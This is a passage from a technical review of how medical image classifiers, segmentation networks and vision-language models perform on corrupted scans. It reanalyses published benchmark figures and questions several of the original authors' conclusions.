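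These comparisons can't show that the transformer design itself is responsible. Di Salvo and colleagues started all five networks from weights learned on ImageNet, but developers have often pretrained transformers on more photographs, or with stronger distortions, than the older convolutional networks. A network pretrained on images with heavy noise and colour changes may keep some resistance to them after it learns a medical task.

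Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy loss. VGG16 has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and ViT-B/16 has 87 million, yet VGG16 loses twice as much accuracy. AlexNet, with 62 million, loses less than ResNet50 with 26 million and DenseNet121 with 8 million. Size and accuracy loss may therefore be related among the convolutional networks, but four networks are too few to tell.

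ResNet50's poor result surprised Di Salvo and colleagues because it contradicts the ranking on ImageNet-C. They suggest that training set size may matter. MedMNIST-C is well suited to testing this, since its training sets range from 546 breast ultrasound images to 165,466 tissue images, but the average over all 12 datasets hides any such pattern. Alternatively, the training settings may have suited ResNet50 badly. All five networks had the same learning rate, and ResNet50 was also the least accurate on clean images.

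Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained four small networks from scratch, without pretraining, and tested them on corrupted images. ZACH-ViT, a transformer that ignores where in the image each patch came from, had the best average rank (1.57), and Minimal-ViT, a plain vision transformer, had the worst (3.29). The difference between these two transformers was larger than any advantage transformers had as a group in this test.

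However, the experiment included no ordinary convolutional network, so it can't settle the comparison. All four networks also performed poorly because the training sets were small. On retinal OCT, the best of them, ZACH-ViT, scored only 0.304 on clean images and 0.255 on corrupted ones, where 1 is perfect.

A fair test would give a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size the same pretraining images, distortions and medical data, and train each several times. Bai and colleagues did something close to this with photographs in 2021. They found that transformers still generalised better to unusual images, even without pretraining on a larger dataset, and attributed this to the architecture. It is still unclear whether this carries over to X-rays or tissue slides, so a hospital would do better to compare trained models than to choose by architecture.

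### Are more accurate networks more robust?

Accuracy on clean images only weakly predicts accuracy on corrupted ones. The correlation between error on clean images and error on corrupted images comes to 0.44 across the ten networks in the lymph node test by Zhang and colleagues, and 0.43 across the 13 networks in the cervical cell test. Networks that make fewer errors on clean images tend to make slightly fewer on corrupted ones, but there are many exceptions, and with so few networks the true correlation could be zero.

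A clear exception appears in MedMNIST-C, where VGG16 has the best accuracy on clean images, 1.6 points ahead of ViT-B/16, but is six points behind ViT-B/16 on corrupted ones.

In the comparison by Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, ResNet-50 had the better clean accuracy and was usually more robust too. It was ahead for defocus blur, motion blur, brightening and darkening, though its lead for motion blur was small (40.7% against 40.2%), and it was behind for saturation by only 0.14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that its better clean accuracy does not consistently bring better robustness.

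Longer training can widen the gap between performance on clean and corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues found that clean validation error levelled off after 4,000 training steps, while error on corrupted images then rose by one to two percentage points. A developer who watches only the clean error would see no reason to stop. Saving several versions during training and testing each on corrupted images would reveal the rise with little extra work.

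### Do classifiers become less confident on bad images?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks become less confident as images get worse, which would at least let a network pass the worst images to a doctor. Their confidence score is 0% when confidence always falls as severity rises, and their networks scored between 36% and 54%. The researchers concluded that nearly half of all confidence values are in the wrong order.

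The true share is probably smaller, because the paper's printed formula divides by 10 instead of 15. If the code does the same, 24% to 36% of pairs were in the wrong order, and confidence that changed at random would score 75% instead of 50%.

Even so, confidence is nearly useless for some corruptions. When the hue changed, the worst network scored 72.5%. With a divisor of 10, its confidence was almost unrelated to severity. With 15, its confidence rose more often than it fell, which would be worse.

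The three transformers averaged 45.6% on cervical cells and the convolutional networks 42.7%, so the transformers' small advantage in accuracy did not extend to confidence.

### Scoring an outline instead of a label

The two usual scores for segmentation compare the predicted mask $P$ with a reference mask $G$, which an expert has normally drawn:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}.$$

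Here $|P\cap G|$ is the number of pixels in both masks and $|P\cup G|$ is the number in at least one. Dice and IoU (intersection over union) both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). When the masks partly overlap, IoU is lower than Dice. For example, a Dice of 0.80 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67.

A benchmark that moves the tissue but not the reference mask can badly understate a model's accuracy. Suppose a corruption shifts an image three pixels to the right, and a model outlines the shifted structure perfectly. Measured against the original mask, its Dice score would be 0.85 instead of 1 for a structure of 20 by 20 pixels, and only 0.50 for one of 6 by 6 pixels.

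Moving the mask also requires a different calculation from moving the image. Software usually computes a shifted or stretched image by averaging neighbouring pixels, but averaging the mask's class numbers can produce the wrong class. If 1 means tumour core, 2 means swelling and 3 means healthy tissue, averaging 1 and 3 would label the pixel as swelling. The software should instead copy the class of the nearest original pixel.

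Blur can also shift structures unintentionally. A motion-blur kernel that extends 15 pixels to one side of each pixel moves the centre of every structure by about seven pixels. Centring the kernel avoids this. If a patient moves during a real scan, though, the structure occupies several positions, so there may be no single correct outline.

The same boundary error lowers Dice much more for small structures than for large ones. If a model draws the boundary one pixel too far out on every side, a square of 40 by 40 pixels still scores 0.95, but a square of 4 by 4 pixels scores 0.62. A corruption that slightly softens every edge can therefore have little effect on Dice for a large organ but lower it sharply for a small lesion.

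### Models trained to outline one kind of structure

Boone and colleagues applied ROOD-MRI to three brain segmentation tasks: the hippocampus, the fluid-filled ventricles, and white matter hyperintensities, which are bright lesions common in older people. They found that modern networks were highly susceptible to the simulated changes. Training on altered images helped considerably with the two anatomical structures, but the networks were still not robust on the lesions. Part of the difference may come from the score, since these lesions are often small. The lesions are also harder to define because their size, number and position vary between patients.

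Boone and colleagues compared transformers with U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that combine coarse and fine views of an image. Both were vulnerable to certain types of corruption.

*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) gives a detailed picture for brain tumours, but on computer-generated scans of 60 imaginary patients. The better of its two networks, Attention U-Net, had a Dice of 0.990 on clean scans. At severity level 3 it scored:

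| Corruption | Dice |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.988 |
| Brightness | 0.987 |
| Motion blur | 0.962 |
| Defocus blur | 0.958 |
| Low resolution | 0.955 |
| Missing patches | 0.900 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.486 |
| Contrast | 0.241 |

Blur moves or softens the tumour's boundary by a few pixels, but the tumour still differs in brightness from the surrounding brain. Heavy noise and strong contrast changes disrupt that difference. Blur could do much more harm in real scans, where tumours often fade gradually into healthy tissue.

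Under noise, Dice falls from 0.986 at level 2 to 0.486 at level 3 and 0.089 at level 5. Level 5 noise has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of the brain image, and the designers meant it to be rare in clinics. The result therefore shows the noise level at which the network breaks down, but it doesn't measure how often the network would fail in a hospital.

The two researchers also ran the network 30 times on each slice with some of its units randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and averaged the predictions. Under level 3 noise, the averaged predictions had a Dice score of 0.911, compared with 0.486 for a single run. They credit the averaging for the higher score, but the single run covered all 400 test slices, while the averaged runs covered 120 slices that all contained a tumour.

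Fewer than half of the slices in the dataset contain a tumour. If noise made the network falsely detect tumours in most of the healthy slices, those slices would score close to zero and lower the single-run average to about 0.5. Averaging might then have contributed very little. Scoring both methods on the same 120 slices would show how much it contributed.

Disagreement among the 30 runs is a measure of uncertainty that could warn a doctor when an outline is unreliable. The study tested this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a failed slice has more uncertainty than a successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.992 for contrast changes and 0.843 for noise, but only 0.293 for missing patches and 0.109 for defocus blur. In the last two cases, failed slices usually had less uncertainty than successful ones. The defocus blur figure is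 unreliable because few slices failed. For missing patches, a warning based on uncertainty would tend to flag successful slices rather than failed ones.

For pathology, Huang and colleagues tested four segmentation networks on 172 large images of colon tissue. The table compares U-Net with DCAN, a network that also predicts the contours of structures.

| Dice | U-Net | DCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.781 | 0.783 |
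| Average over 21 corruptions | 0.692 | 0.532 |
| Too little hematoxylin | 0.345 | 0.242 |
| Overexposure | 0.394 | 0.110 |
| Warm colour | 0.675 | 0.117 |
| Venetian cracks | 0.681 | 0.618 |
| Knife line | 0.691 | 0.672 |
| Fold | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Single crack | 0.765 | 0.669 |
| Bubble | 0.775 | 0.775 |

DCAN performs best of the four networks on clean images and worst on corrupted ones. Someone choosing by clean Dice would pick DCAN over U-Net, gaining 0.002 on clean images but losing 0.16 on the average corrupted image.

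Exposure and staining again do the most damage, and bubbles do the least. But knife lines, which did not raise DenseNet121's classification error, lower U-Net's Dice by 0.09. A thin line rarely changes what kind of tissue a patch contains, but it can interrupt the region that a segmentation network has to outline. Classification results are therefore an unreliable guide to which faults matter for segmentation.

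### Segment Anything and its medical versions

Prompting Segment Anything with points instead of a box can affect its results more than the corruption does. Wang and colleagues tested it on robotic surgery, using boxes they drew around each instrument. They also fine-tuned a smaller version to find and label the instruments without prompts. The table gives IoU in percent.

| | With boxes | Fine-tuned, no prompts |
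|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1 | 71.4 |
| Brightness, level 5 | 78.2 | 59.6 |
| Defocus blur, level 5 | 62.4 | 32.5 |
| Contrast, level 5 | 61.1 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian noise, level 1 | 69.5 | 24.3 |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 51.6 | 3.8 |
| JPEG compression, level 1 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 51.0 | 24.0 |

The fine-tuned model's performance collapses under even the mildest noise. Wang and colleagues' figures show that noise harms it much more than blur does, although they single out blur as its main weakness.

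The columns differ partly because the tasks differ. A box gives the model the instrument's location and, in this test, its label, so corruption can only degrade the outline. The boxes are also equally accurate at every level of corruption. A surgeon might draw a worse box on a noisy frame, so the first column probably underestimates the damage in practice.

With box prompts, Segment Anything's IoU under JPEG compression falls by 26 points at level 1 and by only about four more up to level 5. This looks odd because the compression becomes much stronger, and the fine-tuned model declines far more steadily. Segment Anything may have a threshold that even level 1 crosses, but a mistake in preparing the images would give the same pattern. The finding that JPEG is among its worst corruptions needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

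Li and colleagues compared more recent medical versions in 2026. MedSAM is Segment Anything retrained on medical images. RobustMedSAM combines MedSAM's image encoder, which turns the picture into features, with a mask decoder from a version built to withstand corruption, and Li and colleagues then trained the decoder on corrupted medical images. With three points as the prompt, the average Dice on six datasets was:

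| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 0.621 | 0.613 |
| MedSAM | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| RobustMedSAM | 0.620 | 0.719 |

RobustMedSAM scores 0.719 on corrupted images, compared with 0.613 for Segment Anything. Li and colleagues present this as a gain in robustness, but corruption lowers Segment Anything's score by only 0.008, so a more robust model had almost no loss to recover. RobustMedSAM scores 0.099 higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, presumably because during training it was scored only on the outlines it drew on corrupted copies. A hospital whose images are mostly clean would gain nothing by using it instead of Segment Anything.

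MedSAM's performance doesn't drop under corruption because it already fails on clean images. It was trained with box prompts and can't make good use of point prompts.

When given box prompts, MedSAM scores 0.801 on corrupted images and RobustMedSAM scores 0.804. RobustMedSAM's slight lead comes from one dataset of microscope images, BriFiSeg, where it scores 0.505 and MedSAM scores 0.244. On the other five datasets, MedSAM averages 0.891 and RobustMedSAM averages 0.851. MedSAM, the older model, is therefore usually the better choice for a user who can draw a box.

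Segment Anything loses little on average, but it has a serious weakness with simulated patient motion, which lowers its Dice on prostate MRI with point prompts from 0.639 to 0.453. Two types of MRI noise have much less effect, with Dice scores of 0.591 and 0.665. RobustMedSAM scores 0.779 under motion, so in this case it does correct a real failure. On six datasets absent from its training, its overall lead over Segment Anything is smaller (0.493 against 0.455), and it does worse on one of the three datasets of thin blood vessels.

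Cui and colleagues compared several fine-tuning methods on MedSAM and on SAM-Med2D, another medical version of Segment Anything, and concluded that the choice of method largely determines robustness. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On average across both models, corruption lowered IoU by 0.025 after full fine-tuning and by 0.048 after LoRA.

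The separate results support this much better for one model than for the other. The table gives the loss of IoU under generic corruptions.

| | Skin lesion | Brain tumour | Optic disc | Optic cup | Bowel polyp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| SAM-Med2D, full | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
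| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.106 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

Corruption reduces MedSAM's accuracy less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on three of the five tasks. LoRA's main disadvantage is lower accuracy on clean scans. On brain tumours, for example, the clean IoU is 0.762 with LoRA and 0.878 with full fine-tuning, so the fully tuned model remains far ahead on corrupted scans even though its accuracy drops slightly more.

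Cui and colleagues also stress that nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions are modality-specific, such as light reflections in endoscopy. But about ten would be expected if modality-specific and generic corruptions were equally harmful, because 28 of the benchmark's 40 corruptions are modality-specific. The exact expected number is unclear because each dataset received only the corruptions for its own modality. In fully fine-tuned MedSAM, modality-specific corruptions did more damage than generic ones on skin lesions, optic discs and optic cups, but less on brain tumours and polyps.

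## How well do vision-language models hold up?

In MedQ-Deg, the broadest test of vision-language models on degraded medical images, mild degradation lowered the average model's accuracy by about one percentage point and severe degradation by about six. In smaller tests, the change ranged from a slight gain to a loss of more than 25 points. The results vary partly because many of the models did little better than guessing on clean images, which left little room for their accuracy to fall.

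Some vision-language models match an image to one of several text labels, and others write an answer to a question about the image.

### Models that match images to labels

A matching model consists of two networks. One turns the image into a list of numbers $f_v$, and the other turns each label, written as a short phrase, into a list $f_c$ of the same length. Developers train the two networks on images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar lists. To classify a new image, the software computes the cosine similarity between the image and every label,

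$$S_c=\frac{f_v\cdot f_c}{\|f_v\|\,\|f_c\|},$$

and picks the label with the highest value. The model needs no training on the dataset in question. A corruption changes only $f_v$, so the prediction changes only if the image's list moves closer to a different label.

Imam and colleagues tested four such models as their developers released them. CLIP learned from 400 million ordinary images with captions, while MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP learned from medical ones. They added a fifth model of their own, which they had tuned on a tenth of the clean training images. MediMeta-C's five datasets, seven corruptions and five severity levels give 175 corrupted test sets. Averaging the accuracies in their appendix over the five datasets gives:

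| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| MedCLIP | 39.9% | 38.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| UniMedCLIP | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| Tuned model | 69.8% | 54.8% |

The four untuned models that Imam and colleagues tested can hardly do the tasks, even on clean images. They score between 8.6% and 17.8% at telling apart eight types of blood cell, where random guessing would score 12.5%. On mammograms, UniMedCLIP scores exactly 39.57% on clean images and under each of the seven corruptions, as it would if it gave every mammogram the same label. Imam and colleagues conclude that existing models degrade severely under corruption, but in their own figures three of the four untuned models score slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones.

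The same thing seems to have happened with retinal photographs. The accuracy of CLIP and UniMedCLIP stays near 79% whatever the corruption, and BiomedCLIP's stays near 21%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are presumably the shares of the two classes, and each model was giving nearly every photograph one label. This may explain why Imam and colleagues found all models fairly resilient on these photographs, though they suggest that the anatomical context protects them. BiomedCLIP's corruption error is 372 on a scale where CLIP scores 100, but its clean error on the same scale is 364, so corruption accounts for little of the gap between the two models.

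Corruption lowered accuracy when a model could classify the clean images well. MedCLIP, which was trained largely on chest X-rays, correctly classified 80.1% of the clean pneumonia X-rays from MedMNIST. Its accuracy was 78.7% under brightness changes but only 38% to 54% under the other six corruptions, about the same as guessing between two classes. On blood cells, the tuned model fell from 80% to 43%, the largest loss on that dataset, but was still more than twice as accurate as CLIP.

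### Models that answer questions

A question-answering model also starts by turning the image into numbers. A connecting layer then converts these numbers into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model replies based on the image and the question. The reply can be wrong because the model misread the image, but it can also be a refusal or an answer in a form the scoring software does not recognise.

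Cheng and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could classify images as normal or diseased. They used GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and MedGemma, with BiomedCLIP for comparison. Average accuracy on clean images was 0.645 for brain MRI, 0.602 for retinal OCT and 0.604 for chest X-ray, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Llama 3.2 labeled most images diseased, while MedGemma labeled most normal.

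Weak artefacts lowered accuracy by 3.3% of its clean value on MRI, 9.1% on OCT and 10.5% on X-rays, or roughly two, five and six percentage points. The six-point loss on X-rays is more than half of the models' lead over guessing. Noise caused the largest drop, lowering BiomedCLIP's accuracy on X-rays from 0.760 on clean images to 0.466.

Some artefacts raised accuracy. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected brain tumours with an accuracy of 0.739 after cropping, 13.3% better than on the uncropped scans. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping drew attention to the brain by removing blank background. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the gain, but treating the results as two independent samples of 200 images gives about 0.06. Both conditions used the same images, so a paired test would be better and might give stronger evidence.

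GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI rose by 8.9% when the software added uneven brightness (a bias field), probably because of fewer refusals rather than better image reading. GPT-4o sometimes declined to give a medical opinion, which Cheng and colleagues counted as an error, and some models answered more questions when the images had weak artefacts. Refusals also depended on the prompt's wording. On chest X-rays with simulated motion, GPT-4o detected 81% of the diseased cases when it had to reply with only a category, but 33% when asked for step-by-step reasoning, because it refused more often.

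*Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobustMed-Bench, which applies six artefacts to CT, MRI and X-ray images. Its main dataset has 1,500 questions from SLAKE, a public collection. About a third are closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers and are scored by accuracy. Open questions are scored by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. This is a crude measure in medicine, since "left lung" gets half marks when the right answer is "right lung".

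The table shows both scores on clean CT images and on images with sparse-view artefacts (streaks from too few scanner angles).

| | Closed, clean | Closed, sparse-view | Open, clean | Open, sparse-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6 | 78.2 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7 | 65.7 | 34.8 | 29.1 |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7 | 64.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 | 60.7 | 45.0 | 31.9 |
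| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 78.6 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 59.8 |

GPT-5-Mini loses almost no accuracy on closed questions, while two of the open models lose more than ten points. Every model loses at least five points on open questions, where it has no given answers to choose from.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model for which Xu and colleagues give results on all six artefacts in their main comparison. Its accuracy on closed MRI questions fell from 77.0% to 54.1% under aliasing, in which anatomy outside the field of view folds over onto the image. It fell by 6.6 points under motion and 1.6 under banding. The model's MRI accuracies are all multiples of 1/61, so there were presumably 61 closed questions. If so, it answered one fewer question correctly under banding and 14 fewer under aliasing.

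Corrupting the questions also lowered the model's accuracy. Typing errors reduced it by two to five points, but adding unrelated sentences reduced it by 17, a larger drop than five of the six image artefacts caused. Irrelevant history in a referral note might therefore reduce accuracy more than a moderately bad scan.

### MedQ-Deg: a small average loss

Liu and colleagues built MedQ-Deg from multiple-choice questions in three public collections. They degraded each image in three ways, chosen at random from those that suited its modality, and applied each at two severity levels set by radiologists. Of the 24,894 questions, 4,306 have clean images and 20,588 have degraded ones. The images cover MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, dermoscopy, pathology and endoscopy.

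Forty models answered the questions, each with a single letter and no explanation. Averaging the published accuracies by type of model gives:

| | Clean | L1 (mild) | L2 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 commercial models | 65.9% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| 21 general open models | 58.6% | 57.3% | 52.8% |
| 10 medical models | 63.7% | 62.5% | 57.9% |
| All 40 | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% |

Liu and colleagues' tables do not support their descriptions of "severe robustness deficiency" and "catastrophic collapse". Scores were 3.6 points lower on degraded images than on clean ones, averaged over both severity levels and the five groups of degradation. Gemma-3 (27B) had the largest drop at L2, 8.6 points, and three models scored slightly higher at L1 than on clean images.

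A loss of 5.8 points at L2 still matters. It raises errors per hundred questions from about 38 to 44, on images that the radiologists considered difficult but readable. This is a net figure, and some answers will have changed from wrong to right, so degradation probably altered more than six answers in a hundred.

Medical training made no visible difference to the size of the loss. At L2, the medical models and the general open models each lost 5.8 points on average, and the commercial models lost 5.7.

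### Acquisition artifacts and rotation cost the most

The type of degradation mattered more than the type of model:

| Group | What it contains | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | CT streaks from missing angles; MRI undersampling, ghosting and bias field; blood cells and dark spots on slides | 5.4 |
| Motion | Rotation, shifting | 4.6 |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, low-dose CT | 3.2 |
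| Resolution and blur | Low resolution, motion blur, Gaussian blur, bubbles | 3.0 |
| Intensity | Brightness, exposure, contrast | 2.0 |

Acquisition artifacts and motion reduce accuracy more than twice as much as changes in intensity do. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of artifacts to the models' training on everyday photographs, which never contain CT streaks. Medical models would then be expected to lose less accuracy, but artifacts lowered theirs by 5.5 points and that of the general open models by 5.3. Perhaps the medical training images were also mostly free of artifacts.

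"Motion" is a misleading name for the second group. Of its 2,992 questions, 2,718 (91%) have a rotated image. Motion blur is in the blur group, and ghosting, which comes from breathing or heartbeat during an MRI scan, is in the artifact group. So the result mainly shows that the models have trouble with rotated images. Cheng and colleagues also found that rotation lowered performance in all their applications, and they suspect that the models had mostly seen medical images in one orientation.

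The groups also differ in their mix of modalities. More than half of the questions with artifacts are about CT, whereas intensity changes apply to every modality. Some of the gap between 5.4 and 2.0 points could therefore come from differences between CT and other images. Comparing streaks with brightness changes on the same CT questions would settle this.

### How many questions are behind each skill?

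Liu and colleagues sort the questions into six tasks and 30 skills of very unequal size. Disease diagnosis accounts for 12,908 of the degraded questions (63%), treatment for 148, and basic science for 104. Six skills have fewer than ten questions, and "surgical treatment selection" has two, which may well be one question at two severity levels.

The published treatment scores only weakly support the finding that treatment is the task most resilient to degradation. They are all multiples of 1/52, so each score seems to come from only 52 answers, with each answer worth nearly two percentage points. Several models also had no accuracy to lose, and three of them got every treatment question on degraded images wrong.

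Guessing should get some multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero suggests a problem with the answer format. The scoring software looks for a single letter and otherwise takes the first capital letter in the reply. If it does this literally, it reads "The answer is C" as T and marks it wrong. Models may be more likely to write a full sentence when an exam-style question asks about treatment.

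The small tasks also distort the overall average. The 40 models average 36.6% on degraded images when all six tasks count equally, but about 58% when every question counts equally.

### Does consistency fall with image quality?

A doctor could still use an unreliable model safely if it became visibly less certain on bad images. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, with a setting that allows the answers to vary, and measured how far the answers agreed. If a share $p_i$ of the answers chose option $i$ out of $K$ options, the confidence on that question is

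$$C=1-\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i}{\log K}.$$

The fraction is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how scattered they are, divided by its largest possible value. For a question with four options:

| Ten answers | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.77 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 2 and 2 | 0.01 |

The calibration shift, $\Delta=\bar C-A$, is the average confidence over all questions, $\bar C$, minus the accuracy, $A$. Liu and colleagues interpret a positive value as overconfidence, zero as good calibration and a negative value as underconfidence.

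Confidence and accuracy are not on the same scale, however. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a confidence near 0 and an accuracy of 0.25. Its calibration shift of about −0.25 counts as underconfidence, even though a model that is guessing should give scattered answers. Changes in the shift are therefore easier to interpret than its level.

Liu and colleagues found that the shift was positive for all 40 models and grew as the images got worse. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little ability to overrate themselves. A model shows the effect if its accuracy falls from the clean images to L2 and its calibration shift does not fall. The change in the shift is

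$$\Delta_{L2}-\Delta_{L0}=(A_{L0}-A_{L2})-(\bar C_{L0}-\bar C_{L2}),$$

so the effect appears whenever accuracy falls and consistency does not fall by more. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.64 and its confidence from 0.90 to 0.86. Its shift grows from 0.20 to 0.22, and the model counts as more overconfident even though its answers have become less consistent. A model that always repeats its first answer has a confidence of 1 and shows the effect after any loss of accuracy, however small.

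A model could pass under this definition, but none of the 40 did. This is a reason to doubt that asking a model the same question several times will reliably detect bad images. It is weaker evidence that the models lack awareness of their own limits, because agreement between repeated answers is not a model's estimate of its chance of being right.

Weaker models also have a larger calibration shift than stronger ones, largely because the shift is calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence. Two models with a confidence of 0.90 and accuracies of 0.74 and 0.47 have shifts of 0.16 and 0.43, even though they are equally consistent.

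If a model's wrong answers are less consistent than its right ones on the same degraded images, a hospital can send the inconsistent cases to a radiologist. For clinical use, this difference matters more than the calibration shift, which cannot show it because it compares two averages.

### Can the models recognise a bad image?

A model can also report that an image is too poor to read. With strong artefacts, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested did so for 19% of MRI scans, 13% of OCT scans and 12% of X-rays. These rates depended heavily on the prompt. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely, but 5% when the prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal". The type of artefact also mattered. The earlier version flagged 94.5% of very noisy MRI scans and no strongly rotated ones, though a rotated scan is arguably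 not a bad image.

MedGemma correctly flagged 78% of real retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had marked as ungradable. It did badly on photographs that were poor but still readable, where its accuracy was 41% lower than on good photographs and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it classified as healthy, was 77.5% lower. It apparently mistook poor image quality for disease. On chest X-rays, its written reasoning contradicted its final answer in 20% of cases with clean images and 43% with weak simulated motion.

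Ouaari and colleagues asked 16 open models to rate the quality of MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 21% on average, while changes in brightness lowered them by less than 1%. Some models gave higher ratings to damaged images. InternVL-14B rated mammograms 31% higher after impulse noise was added. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the specks for clinical features such as calcifications.

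The models' average ratings for clean images also varied widely, from 1.5 to 4.0, so a hospital that rejected every image rated below 3 would discard nearly all images with one model and few with another.

Irrelevant text changed the ratings of clean images about as much as pixelation did. A note that the image came from a world-class institution raised them by 17%, and a note that it came from an old device lowered them by 15%. These changes are relative to a prompt with no note, so some of the effect may come from adding any sentence at all. This seems to be the case for InternVL-8B, whose ratings of one set of mammograms rose by 96% on average across all the notes, including the unflattering ones.

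Ouaari and colleagues did not compare the ratings with radiologists' ratings, so it is unclear whether 21% is the right penalty for pixelation, or whether the models should have accounted for brightness, which a radiologist can often correct on the screen.

### Answers from text and images seen in training

A model can answer some medical questions without the image, because the wording or the answer options reveal the answer. Including these questions in a benchmark makes the measured effect of corruption smaller. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions from the text alone. Of the other 50, it gets 30 right with clean images and 24 with corrupted ones. Its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, but its accuracy on the questions that need the image falls from 60% to 48%.

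The radiologists' review of MedQ-Deg should have removed questions that can be answered without the image, but a radiologist may not notice a pattern in the answer options that a language model can exploit. Liu and colleagues do not report a run with the images removed, which would be a simple way to measure how much of the 61.5% clean accuracy depends on the images.

Training data also complicate the results. Lingshu-7B's developers trained it on SLAKE, the source of RobustMed-Bench's questions. On open questions about clean CT images, it scores 75, while the other four models score between 35 and 49. Under sparse-view artefacts it loses 15 points, the largest drop of the five, but still scores highest. Training on SLAKE probably taught the model how the reference answers are worded, which raises its score because scoring is based on words shared with those answers. It may also have made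 the clean images familiar, in which case part of the drop comes from no longer recognising them.

The questions in MedQ-Deg come from public collections as well, so any of the 40 models may have been trained on some of them, and the developers of the commercial models do not disclose their training data. This could distort the results in either direction. A model may fail to recognise a familiar image once it is degraded, which exaggerates the loss in accuracy, or it may recognise the image and repeat a memorised answer, which understates the loss. A test on unpublished hospital images would avoid both problems.

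### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other commercial models in these tests, so the accuracies above are out of date. Results for successive OpenAI models in MedQ-Deg give some idea of whether progress on clean images brings robustness with it:

| | Clean | L2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 59.7% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 62.0% | 4.0 |
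| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.6% | 62.2% | 6.4 |

The loss does not shrink steadily from one model to the next. Even so, a model that answered 85% of the clean questions correctly and lost six points at L2 would score 79% on severely degraded images, which is higher than any of the 40 models scored on clean ones. A hospital would have good reason to prefer such a model, but would still need to measure the model's own loss rather than assume it has the same weaknesses as GPT-5.

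## Does training on the corruptions help, or does it spoil the test?

Training on the corruptions helps, but it also spoils the test. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a classifier on the MedMNIST-C corruptions, its performance on images with those corruptions rose by 9.2 points. More than half of that gain disappeared when they kept the tested category of corruption out of training.

Training on altered copies of images is a form of data augmentation, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes as a dominant approach to making networks robust to corruption. Targeted augmentation uses corruptions chosen for the imaging modality, while generic augmentation applies the same kinds of changes to any image.

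### The MedMNIST-C experiment

Each time the network trains on an image, the software by Di Salvo and colleagues first picks one corruption from the dataset's list, or none, with equal chances. It then draws the strength uniformly between the settings for levels 1 and 5, so training also includes strengths between the test's five levels.

The network trains on unaltered images less often as the list of corruptions grows. An unaltered image comes up one time in 16 with the 15 dermoscopy corruptions, and one time in seven with the six OCT corruptions.

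Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on each of the 12 datasets and measured its AUC (area under the ROC curve) on the corrupted test images. AUC here is the percentage chance that the network gives a diseased image a higher disease score than a healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if a corruption raised every disease score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, although many healthy patients might cross the threshold for a positive result.

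The experiment included three generic methods. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. RandAugment applies random operations, such as changes in contrast or sharpness. The researchers limited it to one operation at a time to match their own method.

| Training method | Average gain in AUC on corrupted images (points) |
|---|---|
| CutMix | 1.0 |
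| MixUp | 2.7 |
| RandAugment | 3.9 |
| Targeted augmentation, tested category held out | 4.0 |
| Targeted augmentation, all corruptions | 9.2 |

The gains are relative to an average AUC of 84.1 without augmentation. The averages for CutMix and MixUp cover only 11 datasets, because neither method directly supports the larger chest X-ray dataset, where one image can have several labels.

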